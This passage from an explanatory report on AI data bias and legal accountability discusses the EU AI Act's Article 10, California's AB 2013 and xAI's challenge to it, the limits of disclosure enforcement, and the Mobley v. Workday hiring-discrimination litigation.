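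### A ledger for the people affected

Audit trails mainly record what companies do. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" that also records what members of the public contribute, such as labels, workshop comments and reports of harm. It would state how organisers recruited contributors, what they consented to and what they earned. It would also link each contribution to any change that followed, and to a test that developers could repeat on later versions.

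If one of the 50 women complained about her label, the ledger could link her complaint to the corrected file and to a test that checks whether the next file again labels borrowers as defaulters when they have repaid. She could see whether her complaint had changed anything, and it would be harder for the bank to repeat the error without anyone noticing.

Mushkani adds two incentives. "Capability Vouchers" would let chosen community representatives restrict or pause part of a system, and "Participation Credits" would support payment to people whose tests remain useful. Both would bind only an organisation that agreed to adopt them. The bank could decline, or adopt the ledger without the vouchers, unless a regulator or a contract required it to adopt them.

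The design draws on documents from four urban planning projects, including one in which Montreal residents helped label images of public spaces. Participants had chosen to join those projects, but most people in a loan file or a web scrape don't know they are in it and would need to find out before they could contribute. Mushkani has checked that the records fit the proposed format, but the design has not yet been tried in a working system.

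Canada's public register of government AI, which the federal government released in November 2025, shows that an institution's published records can still have gaps. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed the entries for all 409 systems in the register, but not the systems themselves. The entries have fields for each system's purpose, users, developer and data sources, but reveal little about how staff use their own judgement or handle uncertain results. The researchers conclude that the register lets the public see that a system exists but gives no one a way to contest what it does, although 86% of the systems are for internal use.

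## What does the law require, and can it be enforced?

Datasheets and audit trails make a company accountable only if an outsider can demand them and impose a penalty. Legislators have tried to give outsiders that power. The EU sets requirements for the data behind high-risk systems, and both the EU and California require some developers to publish a description of their training data. US employment law has little on data and deals mainly with who gets hired.

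### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 applies to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that score loan applicants, rank job candidates or control part of a medical device. The duties fall on the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name. The provider's procedures must cover, among other things:

- where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected them
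- how people labelled, cleaned and combined the data
- what the data are supposed to measure
- whether they contain biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and how to correct these
- what is missing from the data, and how to deal with the gaps.

The datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. They must also suit the place and people the provider intends the system for.

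These duties address some sources of bias better than others. The requirement for representative data addresses representation bias. A provider may discover measurement bias when it has to state what its data measure, because it must ask what a label such as "defaulted" records. Historical bias is harder to address because the records can be accurate, complete and representative. The provider must still examine them for bias, but Article 10 does not specify what to do about a real difference between groups.

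In the lending example, the software firm is the provider, and it can't tell which of the women's recorded defaults are false. Article 10 puts no duty on the bank, which only supplied the records. The firm could refuse to buy the data unless the bank checked its labels, but it would first have to suspect a problem.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, note that phrases such as "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible" keep the standard achievable. The same wording also makes a breach harder to prove. Suppose the bank built its own scoring model, making it the provider, and a regulator objected that women made up 10% of its records but half its applicants. The bank could reply that 1,000 records are enough to estimate women's default rate with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The regulator might answer that only 300 of those women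 had an employment gap, and that the standard error for them is nearly twice as large. Article 10 sets no numerical threshold that would resolve the dispute.

The EU is relying on technical standards to make the duties more specific. Once the EU has published a reference to a finished standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Two of the planned standards are prEN 18283, on bias, and prEN 18284, on dataset quality. The prefix "prEN" marks them as drafts, so following them does not give a provider that presumption.

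Late standards have also delayed the law. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the compliance date for providers of systems for sensitive uses, including hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the preamble, the EU blamed slow work on standards and delays in setting up national authorities and procedures, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

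The permission in Article 4a to use sensitive data when looking for bias took effect before the duty in Article 10 to look for it, so that providers could prepare. A company that sells hiring software may therefore already use such data to look for bias, but Article 10 does not require it to look until December 2027. Some systems may never have to comply, because the Act generally exempts those already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly or a public authority uses them.

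Once the duties apply, national authorities will be able to demand a provider's training data and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Publishing a description of the data

Article 10 of the AI Act covers particular uses, such as hiring. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, and requires providers to publish a summary of the content used to train them. California has a similar law, Assembly Bill 2013.

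| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026, for anything released since 2022 |
| Format | An official template | Any format that covers twelve topics |
| Public enforcement | The European Commission | No named agency; probably the state's Attorney General |
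| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $2,500 per violation |
| Private lawsuits | No explicit right to sue | Possible, but only for people who lost money because of the breach |

AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information on twelve topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets, the size of the datasets, the types of data in them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work. Developers must also state when the data were collected, how and why they cleaned them, and whether they used synthetic data. None of the topics covers how well the data represent different groups of people.

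The law covers both free and paid products and doesn't exempt small companies. Developers must update their training data summaries when they substantially change a system, for instance by fine-tuning it. These summaries can still be very general. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's summary, which groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Readers can learn from it that the company began collecting data in about 2018, but not how much of the text is in a given dialect or who labelled it.

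### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it published a brief summary that it said gave away no trade secrets. It argued that fuller compliance would take its trade secrets without compensation, that the law violated its right to free speech by forcing it to publish, and that the wording was too vague to follow.

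On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law for xAI while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) sets out his reasons. He accepted that xAI faced a real risk of enforcement and so had a right to sue. But he found its trade secrets claim too abstract, because xAI had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. He was also unpersuaded by the complaint that "dataset" was undefined, since xAI used the word without difficulty throughout its own filing.

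The speech argument was directly about bias. xAI claimed that California wanted to expose "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and so influence its models' output, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Bernal replied that the phrase came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law suggested a plan to influence the models. He treated the summaries as consumer information, a kind of commercial speech with less constitutional protection. California therefore had to show only that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win even under this easier test, but he did not find it likely.

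This reasoning may make it harder to turn AB 2013 into a law about bias. An auditor would learn more if developers had to report, for example, how often pictures of Black people in their training data have captions about crime. But xAI could more plausibly argue that this requirement is an attempt to change what models produce.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief that this free-speech organisation filed on California's side in July. It argued that courts should review laws more leniently when they add accurate information about commercial products. California told the court that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases might come from. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end.

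The Ninth Circuit had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI reported, and developers still have to comply with the law. The appeal concerns only whether to protect xAI from the law until the case ends. A trial court would still have to decide whether the law is constitutional.

### What outsiders would need to see

Shen and colleagues think disclosure laws have three gaps: between a law's aims and the information it requires, between the requirement and its enforcement, and between publication and any change in what companies do. To show the first gap, they rank the kinds of access an outsider might have and match them to what the outsider wants to know.

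| Access | What an outsider gets | Use in checking for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Sources, processing steps, suppliers and information about labellers | Shows whether the developer reports using varied sources |
| Membership queries | A yes or no on whether the data include a given document | Lets people check for their own work or personal details |
| A subset | Part of the data | Can show how well groups are represented, if the sample is large and random |
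| Full access | All the data | Can show how well groups are represented, including rare ones |

The EU summary rule and AB 2013 require only documentation. Yet Shen and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs the whole dataset or a sufficiently large random sample to check whether the data are representative.

An auditor can often check who is represented in a dataset by examining a random sample. If women made up 10% of a file and the auditor drew 2,500 records, the estimate of their share would have a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. Rare groups are harder to examine this way. Software classed 0.07% of the pages in the web corpus C4 as African American English, so a random sample of 10,000 pages would contain about seven of them, too few to tell whether such pages are mostly ordinary writing or song lyrics. The company must not choose the sample itself, since it could pick records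 that make the data look balanced.

The authorities' power under the AI Act to demand training data for high-risk systems would fill much of this gap. But that power doesn't help journalists or researchers, who have done most of the known audits of web data.

As Shen and colleagues note, representative data don't guarantee a fair model, and no disclosure law covers the algorithm's design choices. Testing a model may therefore reveal more about whether it treats people fairly than reading about its data would.

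### Enforcing disclosure

Supporters of dataset documentation often compare it to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues use the comparison as a warning. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of foods and found that 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Consumers can't sue under federal law, though competitors sometimes do.

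Officials would find a training dataset harder to check than a food product, which they can buy and analyse. A finished model doesn't reveal how many records its developer used, or whether the people in them consented. A model may have learned from a document without ever repeating it. Shen and colleagues also cite research in which language models reproduced passages that did not appear word for word in their training data, so a matching output does not prove that the document was in the data.

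California's AB 2013 names no agency responsible for enforcing it, and there seems to be no clear path to enforcement. The likely route is the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which the Attorney General can seek a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The state's Justice Department has since asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty, so the law may be enforced to some extent.

Developers still have an incentive to disclose little. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books or personal data gives others evidence for a much more expensive lawsuit. A penalty of a few thousand dollars for an inadequate summary may look cheap by comparison, although the total would depend on how a court counted violations.

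Even accurate summaries may not change what companies do. US home buyers can receive 50 different disclosure forms, which Shen and colleagues say overwhelm them without stopping predatory lending. If every developer trains on as much of the web as it can get, customers who dislike one company's data also have no better alternative. Companies can also respond in unhelpful ways. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because companies risked less by declaring it than by leaving it out. A developer could similarly list thousands of sources without indicating which ones matter.

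Most of this evidence comes from food, mortgages and privacy notices, because AB 2013 had only just taken effect when Shen and colleagues published their paper. One helpful difference is that consumers don't have to read training data summaries themselves, because researchers can do it for them. Shen and colleagues recommend writing the rules with such intermediaries in mind. They also want each law to have one clear aim, a standard format, and a responsible agency with enough money and staff.

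### Judging the result instead of the data

A rejected applicant who sues for discrimination does not have to prove that a dataset was faulty. US law recognises two main kinds of claim. In a claim of disparate treatment, the applicant argues that the employer intentionally treated people differently because of a protected attribute. In a claim of disparate impact, the applicant argues that an apparently neutral practice excludes one group disproportionately, whatever the employer intended. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex among other attributes, a disparate impact case has three steps:

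1. The applicant identifies a practice and shows that it excludes a protected group disproportionately.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful practice that would exclude fewer members of the group.

The hiring model in the opening section selected 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B. The gap of 30 percentage points is 4.4 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and a rejected applicant from group B could probably get past the first step. The employer would answer that the model accepted 80% of qualified applicants in both groups. The court would then have to decide whether the label "qualified" reflected the ability to do the job or a manager's opinion of it,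 which is a question of measurement bias.

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets employers defend themselves against a claim by showing that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is a less demanding test than business necessity.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important test of how this law applies to AI hiring tools is a case against Workday, which sells recruitment and other software to more than 11,500 customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours.

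The plaintiffs in the lawsuit allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so the AI may learn to prefer people who resemble current staff, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). This would be similar to what happened with Amazon's résumé tool. Workday denies the claim and says its software considers only qualifications.

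Workday did not employ or reject Mobley, so he needed a legal basis for suing a software company. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains his argument that Workday acted as the employers' "agent". In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on that theory. She allowed the claims of disparate impact but rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. If the theory survives, a vendor could not escape liability simply because its customers make the final decision. Liability would also fall on one of the parties in a data supply chain best placed to find and correct a fault.

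In May 2025, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim as a group. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin wrote that "[a]llegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." The threshold at this stage is low, and she did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

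Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports her latest ruling, issued on 22 June 2026. She held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as employment gaps. The imagined bank's model did something similar to women who had taken parental leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure for adding it.

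### Proving what the software did

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments, which the court has not yet ruled on:

- There is no evidence that the AI features scored or ranked most of the people who joined.
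- Two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on.
- The data that Workday handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The expert also gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used one of the features and from nearly 500 that did not.

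Without the applicants' ages, nobody can directly compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants, a serious problem that is familiar to auditors. The plaintiffs could try to estimate ages from graduation dates or work histories, but Workday would question the estimates, as critics have questioned guesses about race in lending cases.

The comparison of employers is less convincing. People joined the lawsuit because employers had rejected or ignored them, so their outcomes would look the same whether or not the software made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would include successful applicants too, and would compare the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants at employers with the features switched on and at those with them off. Even then, employers that choose to use the features may differ in other ways.

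The plaintiffs can't rely on rejections alone either. They cite a Workday witness's figures of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024. At that rate, fewer than one application in 13 leads to an offer, so most rejections would happen even without discrimination.

Workday's point about separate features is harder to dismiss. If only one of the three features was biased, an average over all of them could hide the bias or lead people to blame the wrong feature. Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a group claim in 2025, accepting that using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants could be a single policy. She will reconsider the question, with more evidence, at a hearing on 9 March 2027.

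### Less help from the US government

Private lawsuits matter more because federal agencies have withdrawn from this area. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

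Neither measure changed Title VII. Congress wrote the disparate impact test into that law in 1991, and a president cannot repeal it by order. But applicants have lost a powerful ally in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for discrimination at work. The agency cited its own guidance on AI hiring tools when it supported Mobley against Workday's second attempt to have the case dismissed. That guidance has since been deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

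In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the law firm Fisher Phillips predicted that federal agencies would bring few or no new cases of this kind, and that state agencies and private lawyers would bring more. A federal agency can investigate an employer before anyone sues, but people who could sue privately often don't know that software assessed them.

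Some states have tried to fill the gap with new laws. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by algorithms. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued over this law too, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* (2026).

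### What a harmed person could obtain

Suppose a biased hiring tool rejects a woman in the EU. Under the AI Act, she can complain to the national authority and, for many high-risk uses, ask the employer to explain the tool's part in the decision. Once Article 10 applies, the authority could fine the provider or order it to correct the system, but she would receive none of the money. To get compensation, she would have to sue under discrimination or data protection law. Data protection law also gives people a right to have false information about themselves corrected. That would help a woman whom a bank had wrongly recorded as a defaulter, but not an applicant with an accurate record whose score comes from a model trained on other people's false records.

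AB 2013 would do little for a rejected job applicant in California. It covers only generative AI, so it doesn't apply to a tool that only scores applications. If the tool did count as generative, she would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to publish a proper summary. Showing that she lost a job because the tool was biased would not be enough. A court could then order the developer to publish the information or return money it took from her, but could not award her a penalty.

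Discrimination law offers the most redress. An applicant who wins a Title VII claim can get lost pay, a job and an order to change the practice, but proving disparate impact alone does not entitle them to damages for distress or punitive damages. It can still be difficult to work out who would have been hired. If a tool reduced the chance of an offer from 8% to 5% for 1,000 applicants, about 30 of them lost jobs they would have got, but nobody could say which 30. US courts have sometimes divided the lost pay among everyone affected, which here would give each person about 3% of the pay from one job.
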